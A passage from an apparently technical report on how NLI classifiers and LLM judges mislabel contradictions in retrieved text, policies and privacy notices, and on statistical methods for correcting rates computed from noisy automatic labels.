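The LLMs also disagreed with one another far more often on texts that divided the human coders. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several LLMs and sending the texts they disagree on to a person. This is a cheap way to find ambiguous cases, but it would miss pairs like the 38 on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label.

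### When disagreement excuses a model

One could conclude that most of the remaining errors of NLI models are not real errors. Nie and colleagues come close to this view when they write that models have solved most of the pairs on which people agree. The conclusion is fair for the parachute pair. Readers split evenly on it, so a model that picks either label agrees with half of them, and marking it wrong doesn't measure its ability.

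Annotator mistakes explain only some of the answers counted as model errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed answers marked wrong in a related task and found that the annotators had made the mistake in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. Most of the remaining errors were the models' own.

Disagreement among human readers doesn't explain model errors on challenge sets such as HANS, where linguists nearly always chose the intended label. Nie and colleagues drew their conclusion from SNLI and MNLI pairs, on which shortcuts usually work. Choi's results suggest that readers don't disagree much about negation either, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain BERT's failure on MoNLI's negated pairs.

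A model can be clearly wrong even on a pair that readers disagree about. Readers split 56 to 44 between contradiction and neutral on the pair about the men at the bar, and none chose entailment, so a classifier that answers "entailment" has made a mistake.

A developer can separate the two kinds of error by having at least five people label a few hundred pairs from the tool's own documents and reporting accuracy separately for agreed and contested pairs. If readers agree on 150 of 200 pairs, one classifier might match the majority on 145 of the agreed pairs and 15 of the contested ones, while another matches it on 120 and 40. Both score 80% overall, but the second makes six times as many mistakes on pairs where the answer is clear.

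## Searching documents for contradictions with NLI

A company that wants to find conflicting rules in its handbooks doesn't know in advance which sentences to compare. If it compares every sentence with every other one, $M$ sentences make

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

pairs. *CLASH* searches a local government's staff policies, whose 1,755 clauses make about 1.5 million pairs. Nearly all of them are unrelated, so the correct label is neutral. A classifier that wrongly labelled just 1% of them contradictions would give the company some 15,000 false contradictions to read.

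### Sentences about different things

If one document says that John Doe is 34 and another says that John Doe is 61, they contradict each other only if both refer to the same man. The SNLI and MNLI annotators assumed that the two sentences in a pair refer to the same things, so all five labeled the race car and lonely road pair a contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call this assumption reference determinacy and test what happens when it doesn't hold.

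Chen and colleagues used claims from FEVER, which records whether Wikipedia supports or refutes each claim and which page contains the evidence. For each claim, a search program fetched ten passages from the whole of Wikipedia. A RoBERTa classifier trained on several NLI datasets then compared the claim with every sentence in those passages. They separated the sentences on the evidence page from those on other pages, most of which are about a different subject.

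The classifier labelled sentences as contradicting a claim far more often than as entailing it, except when it compared a true claim with sentences from the right page. This is correct when a false claim is compared with the right page. But sentences from the wrong page mostly gave no grounds for either label, whether the claim was true or false. A fact-checking tool that rejects a claim whenever one retrieved sentence is labelled a contradiction would therefore reject many true claims.

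### How many of the labels were wrong

Chen and colleagues then labelled by hand a random sample of the pairs from wrong pages that RoBERTa had labelled entailment or contradiction. The resulting dataset, RefNLI, adds an "ambiguous" label to the usual three, for pairs whose label depends on whom or what the sentences refer to.

| Claim | Wikipedia sentence, shortened | RoBERTa's label | Correct label |
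|---|---|---|---|
| "Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001." | He made his directorial debut in 2009 | Contradiction | Ambiguous, since "he" may be another director |
| "Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits." | Explorations have revealed deposits of rare-earth elements | Contradiction | Neutral |
| "Same Old Love is a work of music." | Performances of the title included one at the 2015 American Music Awards | Contradiction | Entailment |
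| "Buffy the Vampire Slayer is exclusively a Japanese television series." | The "Buffy" comics are based on the television series | Entailment | Contradiction |

RefNLI has 1,143 pairs, of which 905 are neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. RoBERTa had labelled none of them neutral, so it was wrong on at least 79%.

To test whether the training data matter, Chen and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on different combinations of five datasets. They also gave the task to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an LLM from 2023, with eight solved examples in the prompt.

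| Model | Contradiction labels that were right | Real contradictions found | Neutral pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI | 8% | 94% | 22% |
| T5, trained on MNLI | 11% | 94% | 42% |
| T5, trained on ANLI | 19% | 91% | 67% |
| T5, trained on VitaminC | 20% | 83% | 67% |
| T5, trained on all five datasets | 16% | 92% | 54% |
| T5, trained on all except MNLI | 22% | 91% | 72% |
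| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 37% | 59% | 90% |

With ambiguous pairs excluded, the model trained on SNLI labelled about 740 of 1,008 pairs as contradictions, and 62 of those labels were right. That is about 8%, only slightly better than the 6.5% a program would get by labelling every pair a contradiction. Removing MNLI from the training mixture helped, which matters because many tools in 2026 rely on MNLI classifiers. Gemini raised far fewer false alarms but missed four in ten real contradictions.

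These percentages are not error rates for retrieved text in general, because RefNLI contains only pairs that RoBERTa had not labelled neutral, which leaves out the easy unrelated pairs. The T5 models were trained on similar data and probably share many of RoBERTa's mistakes, so the comparison with Gemini is somewhat unfair to them.

### Removing training pairs that share few words

Chen and colleagues suspected that many training pairs with few words in common are contradictions or entailments only because the annotators assumed a shared situation. They therefore measured word overlap with the Jaccard similarity, where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two sentences:

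$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sentences about the race car and the lonely road contain 17 different words between them and share only "a", so $J$ is 1/17, or about 0.06. Chen and colleagues removed every contradiction and entailment with a similarity of 0.15 or less, then adjusted the number of neutral pairs to match.

After training on the remaining pairs, T5 recognised 69% of the neutral pairs, up from 54%. It wrongly labelled roughly 220 pairs as contradictions, down from 326, but it missed five more real contradictions, so the share it found fell from 92% to 85%. This was a clear improvement overall, but still only 20.3% of its contradiction labels were right, up from 15.8%.

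The filter may also have a drawback that RefNLI can't measure. It removes true paraphrases that share few words, and Rajaee and colleagues found that classifiers already miss many entailments of that kind.

Unclear reference could also explain some of the disagreement among human readers. Chen and colleagues examined 500 SNLI and 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, whose readers were not told to assume a shared situation. They found unclear reference in almost half of the pairs, and readers chose neutral more often on those. Chen and colleagues also write that readers confuse neutral with contradiction more when the reference is unclear, but their table of correlations shows the opposite, so that claim remains unsettled.

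### False contradictions from the scoring formula

A tool whose formula ignores the neutral probability can report false contradictions even when it has found the right document. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, used a DeBERTa-v3-base model trained on MNLI, FEVER and ANLI to check 2,035 scientific claims against sentences from each claim's own source. The tool labelled 697 of the 1,587 clinical claims contradicted, although none of them was.

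The tool scores a claim against the five most relevant sentences. It adds up the entailment probabilities, weighted by relevance, to get $S_{\text{ent}}$, and does the same for contradiction to get $S_{\text{con}}$. It then calculates

$$P_{\text{con}} = \frac{S_{\text{con}}}{S_{\text{ent}} + S_{\text{con}}}$$

and reports a contradiction if the result is at least 0.52. Suppose the weighted probabilities are 97% neutral, 1% entailment and 2% contradiction. The classifier has found almost nothing, but $P_{\text{con}}$ is 0.67 and the tool reports a contradiction. In 61.5% of the 978 neutral claims that the tool got wrong, more than 90% of the probability was neutral.

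Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the neutral probability so that four unrelated sentences could not outweigh one that supports the claim. They had also tried a rule that uses only the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities and requires one of them to reach a threshold. That rule would have rejected the example above. It did worse on the 166 claims they used to choose a formula, but none of those claims was neutral, so the comparison could not show the rule's main advantage. Data for tuning a contradiction finder should include many unrelated pairs.

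### Rules that apply to different people

The John Doe problem also arises with policies. A strict leave rule for temporary staff doesn't conflict with a generous one for professors. *CLASH* accounts for this by defining two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action can satisfy both.

A clause often leaves out whom it applies to, or an exception that comes in the next sentence. *CLASH* therefore gives an LLM judge the five clauses before and after each one. The researchers tested this on 100 contradictions they had planted in the local government's policies. Adding the surrounding text cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5, while the planted contradictions it found fell only from 81 to 76. A DeBERTa classifier given the same candidate pairs without the surrounding text found 62 and raised 41 false alarms. In a university's regulations, which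 have separate rules for different groups of employees, the classifier found 38 of 50 and raised 74 false alarms.

Planted contradictions have known answers, but they may be easier to recognise than real ones. *CLASH* also found five real conflicts, including one between two university policies that require different forms for the same discrimination report.

### Four stages of a search through privacy policies

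*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) looked for policies that make a reassuring promise in one place and describe a practice that undermines it in another. The search covered 123 company policies collected in 2026 and 115 website policies collected in 2015. The counts below are for the 2026 policies.

1. **Extraction.** Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash split each policy into short statements and mark each one as a commitment or a practice. The program keeps statements that at least two of the three LLMs extracted, which gave 2,028 commitments and 4,033 practices.
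2. **Filtering and NLI.** The program pairs commitments with practices from the same policy, which makes 95,585 pairs. It drops those about different actors or different stages of data handling, and those with dissimilar meanings, leaving 3,965. The classifier nli-deberta-v3-base, trained on SNLI and MNLI, then scores each pair, and 704 have a contradiction probability of at least 0.5.
3. **Judging.** The same three LLMs judge the flagged pairs by majority vote. A stricter similarity cut-off left only 263 pairs for them, and Brackin added 30 from an earlier run. After he removed one pair with a wrongly typed statement, 32 confirmed contradictions remained, from 15 companies.
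4. **Thematic analysis.** Brackin groups the confirmed pairs by subject. Sharing data with third parties came up in 18 of the 32.

In one confirmed pair, a company promises not to disclose user information to advertise other firms' products, but elsewhere describes disclosing online identifiers through advertising services. The classifier gave this pair a contradiction probability of 1.00.

It gave nearly the same score to many pairs that the judges rejected. One policy states that the company doesn't share video data and that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. This pair scored 0.9997, but all three judges pointed out that the two statements concern different data. Of the 956 pairs judged across both sets of policies, the judges unanimously rejected 562 that had scores above 0.95. So a developer can't remove these false alarms by raising the threshold.

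### The pilot and its conflicting verdicts

An earlier version of the pipeline compared whole passages instead of single statements. Brackin reports a pilot of that version on 318 pairs from 17 of the 2026 policies and 820 pairs from 43 of the 2015 ones. The classifier flagged 71 pairs as contradictions. One reviewer read them and judged 45 genuine, 19 borderline and 7 false.

The panel of LLM judges accepted only 14 of the same 71 pairs, so it must have rejected at least 31 of the 45 that the reviewer called genuine. For one company, it rejected all nine such pairs.

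The panel also confirmed many pairs that the classifier had passed over. Of the 126 pairs it confirmed in the pilot, 112 had scored below the NLI threshold, many of them exactly 0.0. The classifier's performance therefore depends on whose verdicts count as correct:

| Verdicts taken as correct | Share of the 71 flagged pairs that are contradictions | Share of all contradictions that the classifier flagged |
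|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, borderline pairs not counted | 63% | Unknown |
| Reviewer, borderline pairs counted | 90% | Unknown |
| Panel of LLM judges | 20% | 11% |

Two cells are "unknown" because the reviewer assessed only flagged pairs. The panel's 11% would be a very poor result for a search tool, but the figure is only as reliable as the panel. Brackin noticed that when the judges dismissed a pair, they tended to read the promise too literally, explain away the practice as compatible with a broad promise, or rely on a distinction between personal and non-personal data that the promise didn't make.

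### Why a broad promise and a specific practice score low

"We do not sell your personal information" and "We disclose identifiers to advertising partners" can both be true. A company may hold that exchanging data for advertising services is not a sale, although California's attorney general took the opposite view in a 2022 case against the retailer Sephora. Readers see a conflict because they take the promise to imply more than it states. SNLI and MNLI, the datasets used to train many classifiers, contain few contradictions like this. Most of their contradictions deny something in the premise or describe an incompatible scene, but these two sentences use different verbs and neither denies the other. Under the strict standard, neutral is the correct label for this pair.

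The classifier may still miss practices that literally break the promise. Suppose a policy promises not to share personal information with third parties, then describes giving email addresses to advertisers. The classifier has to recognise that an email address is personal information and an advertiser is a third party, then apply the "not" to these specific cases. In the ScoNe tests, DeBERTa-v3-base nearly always failed at a closely related step, carrying a "not" over from a general word to a more specific one.

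Passage length probably made the pilot's results worse. The passages in the 2026 policies have a median length of 97 words, several times that of a typical MNLI premise, and one passage can contain both promises and practices. Brackin did not test how much each cause contributed.

*CLASH* gives firmer evidence of the same weakness, because its researchers knew where the planted contradictions were. Its DeBERTa classifier found only 39% of the contradictions between a specific provision and a general rule, and almost none of those over deadlines or over who has the final say.

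### Why the pilot settles no error rate

Brackin has not repeated the pilot with the current pipeline, which breaks passages into short statements and compares those. The change may have helped the classifier find more contradictions, but the judges now see only the pairs it flags, so no one can tell from their verdicts what it misses. Brackin also no longer has the file behind part of the pilot's count of 126. Recalculating from the closest surviving file gives 132 confirmed pairs, and the classifier had not flagged 90% of them.

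No privacy lawyer has checked the panel's verdicts. Brackin read all 111 contradictions that the panel confirmed in the two main runs and found none clearly wrong, but he knew the verdicts as he read and did not review the rejected pairs in the same way. He discloses that he founded a company that develops related technology. The judges also differed in strictness. On the 2026 policies, the OpenAI model voted for contradiction on 16.4% of pairs and the Google model on 6.5%.

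In August 2026 Brackin reran the pipeline with newer extraction models and three different judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3. Under the original similarity cut-off, the judges confirmed contradictions in 16 of the 123 companies, compared with 15 before. Although the totals are similar, several companies dropped out and others took their place. The two panels of LLMs may also share the same mistakes. The study therefore does not establish an error rate for the classifier or the judges.

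### NLI as a first filter before LLM judges

Brackin uses the classifier to save money, since an LLM judge costs far more per pair. The drawback is that the judge never receives a contradiction that the filter has discarded. If the filter keeps a share $R_f$ of the real contradictions and the judge recognises a share $R_j$ of those, the whole tool finds

$$R = R_f \times R_j$$

In the *CLASH* test, the first stage kept 92 of the 100 planted contradictions and GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of those, so $R$ is 0.92 × 0.83, or 0.76. That stage uses similarity search and a small LLM told to keep any doubtful pair, with no NLI classifier. If the panel's verdicts in Brackin's pilot are right, the NLI filter's $R_f$ is 0.11, so even a perfect judge could find at most 11% of the contradictions.

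*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) accepts the classifier's verdict when its confidence is above 0.99 and sends all other claims to an LLM. On FEVER, the classifier decided 261 of 659 claims (about 40%) this way, and 98.5% of those verdicts were correct. On scientific claims from SciFact-Open, 90.1% of the confident verdicts were correct. The combination scored slightly higher than the LLM alone on both sets (0.940 against 0.933 on FEVER), though such small margins may be chance. The same approach would fail on privacy policies, where all three judges rejected many pairs with scores above 0.99. A confidence threshold that works on encyclopedia claims needs to be tested again on every other kind of text.

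Requiring the classifier and the LLM to agree doesn't solve the problem either. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues labelled a claim "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. With Qwen3 8B as the LLM, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 correct ones. When the two agreed, their verdict was right 91% of the time, so agreement is more useful for deciding which results a person can check last.

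Before relying on any filter, a developer can send a random sample of the discarded pairs to the judges, or better, to a person. In a rerun, Brackin checked the similarity cut-off by having the judges assess every pair that the classifier had flagged. In the 2015 policies, they confirmed 13.7% of the 422 pairs above the cut-off and 12.8% of the 755 below it, so the cut-off would have discarded 97 of the 155 confirmed contradictions. Brackin has not yet run the same check on the NLI threshold in the current pipeline.

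## Rates and rankings computed from NLI labels

Many studies report only a rate computed from the labels, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that contradict a reference text. This rate can be nearly right even when many labels are wrong, because false alarms and missed cases partly cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge raised 8 false alarms and missed 16 cases, yet the rate was only 4 points too low. But when most errors go in the same direction, the rate is wrong however many pairs it covers.

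### A contradiction rate of 32.8% for health answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) tested four LLMs on outbreaks of COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. The LLMs wrote 100 questions from World Health Organization reports and journal articles, and each LLM answered all 100. The classifier bart-large-mnli compared every answer with its source passage.

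| LLM | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini Pro | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 74% | 25% |
| All 400 answers | 5.8% | 61.5% | 32.8% |

Hasan calls the 32.8% alarming and takes it as direct evidence that the answers depart from the sources. But he reports no human check of the labels, and the classifier, bart-large-mnli, gave unrelated text contradiction probabilities of about 0.99 in *Trustworthy RAG*. Chen and colleagues found that most contradiction labels from MNLI-trained models were wrong on retrieved text. Some of the 131 flagged answers may mention things the passage leaves out without contradicting it.

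The paper's cross-check doesn't show whether the contradiction labels are accurate. Hasan compared them with scores from LLM judges, found a correlation of 0.015, and concluded that the two methods measure different things. But the judge scores were artificial because a file was missing during that run, as Hasan discloses. Artificial scores would show almost no correlation with the labels whether or not the labels were right.

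The paper also ranks the LLMs by a combined score, with Mistral-7B first and Gemini Pro last. Half of that score comes from the NLI labels, so the strong correlation between the score and the labels (0.91) doesn't confirm either. The study shows that this classifier labelled 131 of 400 answers as contradictions. One person could read all 400 in a few days and count the actual contradictions.

### Two scores that rank the same systems in opposite order

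Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, studied six systems that explain product recommendations, for instance by writing that a shopper would like a sweater for its cute design. Llama 3 8B extracted short statements from Amazon reviews, and a program joined those from each review into a reference explanation. Kabongo and Guigue then scored how much of each system's explanation the reference supports, in two ways:

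- Llama 3.1 8B judged each of the system's statements against the whole reference.
- DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, compared each statement with the reference statements one at a time, and the highest entailment probability counted.

These are the average scores for cell phones and accessories:

| System | LLM score | NLI score |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% | 11.0% |
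| CER | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| PETER | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| PEPLER | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| NRT | 11.1% | 24.8% |

The two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other. XRec also has the highest LLM score and the lowest NLI score for clothes, beauty products and sports goods. Each test set has more than 22,000 purchases, so chance can't explain the reversal.

Kabongo and Guigue attribute this to the LLM getting the whole reference while the classifier gets one statement. They also suggest that a system can raise its NLI score by writing a few statements that are common in reviews. This fits NRT, whose explanations covered only 3.7% of the reference content for cell phones by the NLI measure. Word overlap may matter too. XRec is built on Llama 2, and if it rephrases more than the older systems, a classifier that misses entailments with few shared words will score it too low. The LLM judge may be biased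 in XRec's favor because the two belong to the same family of models.

The researchers checked the extracted statements by hand but report no human check of either score, so the study doesn't establish which system is most accurate. They stress that both scores are low for every system. This is better evidence than the ranking, but the scores may overstate the problem because each reference comes from a single review. A true remark about a phone case counts as unsupported if that reviewer didn't make it.

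### Tweets for and against false claims

*Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) compares tweets that support false claims about COVID-19 with tweets that oppose them. A search program retrieved 100 tweets for each of 15,374 false claims, and a DeBERTa-v3-base classifier labelled the 1.5 million claim-tweet pairs. After Choi removed neutral tweets, duplicates and tweets with conflicting labels, 264,737 remained, of which 195,922 supported a false claim and 68,815 opposed one.

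This study took more care over its classifier than the other two. The model was trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and then on pairs of COVID-19 claims and tweets that people had labelled. Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the second training step in *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*. That step raised accuracy from 44.7% to 79.6% and the F1 score for opposing tweets from 0.27 to 0.72.

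The version used for the 264,737 tweets was also trained on tweets that GPT-4o wrote, and reached 82.8% and 0.745. Some of those tweets probably had the wrong label. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet claiming that garlic soup cures the virus, one of the four tweets debunked the claim instead.

These scores come from a test set, and Choi reports no hand-checked sample of the 264,737 tweets. The share of tweets that take neither side ranges from 12% to 94% across the four hand-labelled sets behind the classifier. The more such tweets a collection has, the more of them the classifier mislabels as supporting or opposing. The total is therefore enough to say roughly that supporting tweets outnumbered opposing ones in this collection, but 26% is not a reliable estimate of the opposing share.

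Choi's main finding is that the opposing tweets express more sadness, anger and disgust, but the differences are small. For sadness, the effect size is 0.125, so if one tweet is picked at random from each group, the opposing one is sadder about 56% of the time, ignoring ties.

Choi mentions that wrong labels may add noise. Random errors would only shrink a difference like this, but errors that depend on a tweet's tone could create one. Angry tweets probably contain more words like "not" and "never", and a classifier that treats these as signs of contradiction would put too many angry tweets in the opposing group. The finding may still be right, since an earlier study of two COVID-19 topics also found rebuttals angrier than the false claims. Hand-labeling a few hundred angry and calm tweets would show whether the classifier makes different mistakes on each kind.

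### 660 flagged pairs and 170 contradictions

Even a good tool can produce a total far from the truth, as this invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs are contradictions, so the prevalence, or true share, is 2%. The tool's sensitivity, the share of contradictions it flags, is 0.85. Its specificity, the share of other pairs it doesn't flag, is 0.95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
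|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Other pairs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All pairs | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

The tool labels 94.8% of the pairs correctly, but only 26% of the pairs it flags as contradictions really are. An analyst who reported the flagged share as the contradiction rate would give 6.6%, more than three times the true rate. The tool wrongly flags only a few pairs in every hundred, but these outnumber the correct flags because most pairs aren't contradictions.

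If the analyst knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered. The flagged share $p$ consists of the contradictions the tool catches and the other pairs it wrongly flags:

$$p = \theta \, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$ and gets the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

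$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1} = \frac{0.066+0.95-1}{0.85+0.95-1} = \frac{0.016}{0.80} = 0.02$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a measured rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. The tool in the example overstates any rate below 25% and understates any rate above it. Real contradictions are usually rare in a collection of documents, so a raw contradiction rate will usually be too high.

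The correction to Hasan's 32.8% depends heavily on the model's error rates. The formula would give 35% with the invented tool's error rates, but 5% with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Nobody has measured bart-large-mnli's sensitivity and specificity on Hasan's answers, so neither figure is an estimate of the true rate.

### Two forums with the same true rate

A tool that overstates every rate might still rank them correctly, but only if it makes the same errors everywhere. Suppose the 10,000 pairs in the invented example come from a forum where people write literally. A second forum has the same true rate of 2%, but a fifth of its posts are sarcastic. The tool reads sarcasm literally, so its specificity on those posts is only 0.80.

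Of the 9,800 pairs in the second forum that aren't contradictions, 7,840 are sincere and 1,960 are sarcastic. The tool wrongly flags 5% of the sincere pairs and 20% of the sarcastic ones, or 392 of each. Adding the 170 real contradictions it flags gives 954 flags, or 9.5% of the forum's pairs. The second forum appears to contradict itself almost 1.5 times as often as the first, but the difference comes entirely from the tool's errors.

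Correcting both forums with the error rates from the first makes this worse:

$$\frac{0.0954+0.95-1}{0.85+0.95-1} = 0.057$$

The second forum now appears to have a rate of 5.7%, against 2.0% for the first. The formula divides by $q_1+q_0-1$, a measure of tool quality called Youden's J, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and magnifies it more when J is smaller.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models, though with exam answers instead of NLI pairs. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38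 on Qwen's.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each group and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. This check catches the problem in the biology case but misses it on mathematics questions. The two models were practically tied there and the difference in J looked harmless, but the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimated how many comments on news stories in 2022 were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using Google's Perspective classifier and about 1,150 hand-labelled comments from each platform. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms. Using the raw scores as probabilities overstated toxicity on all three by a wide margin.

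Even after calibration, Wu and Resnick's result depended on what they assumed had stayed constant between August 2021, the labelled month, and the weeks of 2022. The first assumption is that comments with a given score remain equally likely to be toxic. The second, which the Rogan-Gladen formula also relies on, is that the distribution of scores stays the same among toxic comments and among non-toxic ones. For late 2022, Twitter's estimated toxicity was higher than Reddit's under the first assumption and lower under the second.

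In their simulations, the wrong assumption produced an estimate of 98% for a true rate of 33% when the classifier was weak, but 63% for a true rate of 60% when it was strong. A better classifier therefore makes comparisons depend less on assumptions that nobody can check.

In May 2022, Perspective also began giving many comments lower scores. An analyst who uses a model that another company hosts may likewise see a rate fall because the model changed, and should label a new sample whenever it does.

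### What 1,000 hand labels buy

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample and report the rate in that sample. At a minute per pair, one reader can label 1,000 pairs in about 17 hours. If three readers each label every pair, the total is about 50 hours. Wu and Resnick advise this approach when someone needs one rate for one collection and the labels are fairly balanced, a case where a classifier adds little.

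When contradictions are rare, it helps to use the classifier to choose which items people label. The table compares four ways of using 1,000 hand labels in the earlier invented example, with a true rate of 2%. The margins of error are approximate, at 95% confidence.

| Use of 1,000 hand labels | Margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, hand labels only | ±0.9 points | The sample is random |
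| Random sample to measure the error rates, then the Rogan-Gladen formula | ±1.7 points | The error rates are the same in the sample and the collection |
| Random sample combined with the tool's labels (prediction-powered inference) | ±0.8 points | The sample is a random part of this collection |
| 300 flagged and 700 unflagged pairs, each group weighted by its size | ±0.5 points | The sample is random within each group |

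All four also assume that the human labels are correct. The formula is the most sensitive to mistakes in them, because a small error in specificity changes the corrected rate so much. If the sample gave a specificity of 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be −0.5%, and if it gave 0.97, the rate would be 4.4%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports such a failure on one dataset, where specificity rested on three hand labels and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

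Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula does better than hand labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even then the formula does better only when the true rate is around 50%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The formula's advantage is that an analyst can reuse the error rates. Someone who tracks contradictions in new documents every month can label one sample and use it to correct each month's total, as long as the tool's error rates stay the same. Combining the sample with the tool's labels, as in the third row, doesn't allow this, because the true rate may have changed since the sample was taken.

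*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs from peer reviews were similar. A check of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. None of those 164 pairs came from two human-written reviews, so the study has to assume that the judge does equally well on such pairs.

Human labels can mislead as well. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it, so a form should hide the tool's label. People and LLM panels may also apply different standards. For nine companies in Brackin's pilot, the panel dismissed every pair that the reviewer had called genuine.

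### Error rates for negated, sarcastic and long texts

A single pair of error rates describes an average over whatever texts the sample contains. If an analyst measures the rates separately for negated, sarcastic and long texts, they can be combined in the proportions of any new collection. In the second forum, four fifths of the posts have a specificity of 0.95 and one fifth has 0.80:

$$q_0 = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

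Using 0.92 in the formula corrects the forum's rate from 9.5% to the true 2%. Separate rates also show developers where the tool fails, which they need to know to repair it.

Each additional kind of text requires more hand-labelling. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within 3 points takes about 200 hand-labelled pairs that aren't contradictions, and measuring a specificity of 0.80 takes about 680. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires real contradictions. If 2% of pairs are contradictions, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has only about 20, spread over every kind of text.

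The method also assumes that the analyst can sort the texts by type. A program can count words and find most negations, but sarcasm detectors make too many mistakes for this purpose, so people would have to estimate the sarcastic share from a sample. An analyst who only wants to compare two forums will find it simpler to hand-label a random sample from each, which includes the sarcastic posts in the right proportion.

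### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, the method in the table's third row, starts from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and uses the tool to adjust for the luck of the draw:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of contradictions among the hand labels, $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the tool flags in the whole collection and in the sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the tool's labels get. Suppose people find contradictions in 2.6% of the sample. The tool flags 7.8% of the sample but only 6.6% of the collection, so contradictions are probably more common in the sample than in the collection. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the estimate falls to 2.6 − 0.25 × (7.8 − 6.6) = 2.3%.

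According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased even if the tool is biased, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as one from the hand labels alone. A poor tool gets a $\lambda$ near zero, so its labels have almost no effect on the estimate. In the invented example the gain is modest, since 1,000 hand labels plus the tool give an estimate about as precise as 1,250 hand labels alone. Each new collection needs its own hand-labeled sample.

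Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to questions such as whether contradictions are more common in one year than another. It gives every text a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

The prediction for text $i$ is $g_i$, the human label is $Y_i$, $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of entering the sample. A text that nobody labelled keeps its prediction. If people label one text in ten, each labelled text represents ten, so the error in its prediction counts ten times. The analyst then runs the usual statistics on the corrected values.

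*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that the method works however biased the predictions are, but only if the analyst knows each text's chance of selection and no text has a chance of zero. Labelling whichever texts look interesting breaks this rule. Replacing the tool's label with the human one wherever there is one also breaks it, since the errors in all the other texts remain.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked whether the predictions should be labels or probabilities. Saving only the label discards the difference between an LLM that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B give the probability of each category for news sentences, online comments that may be hate speech, and reports of protests. They then used either the probabilities or the most likely label to estimate how the categories vary with factors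 such as the news outlet's politics.

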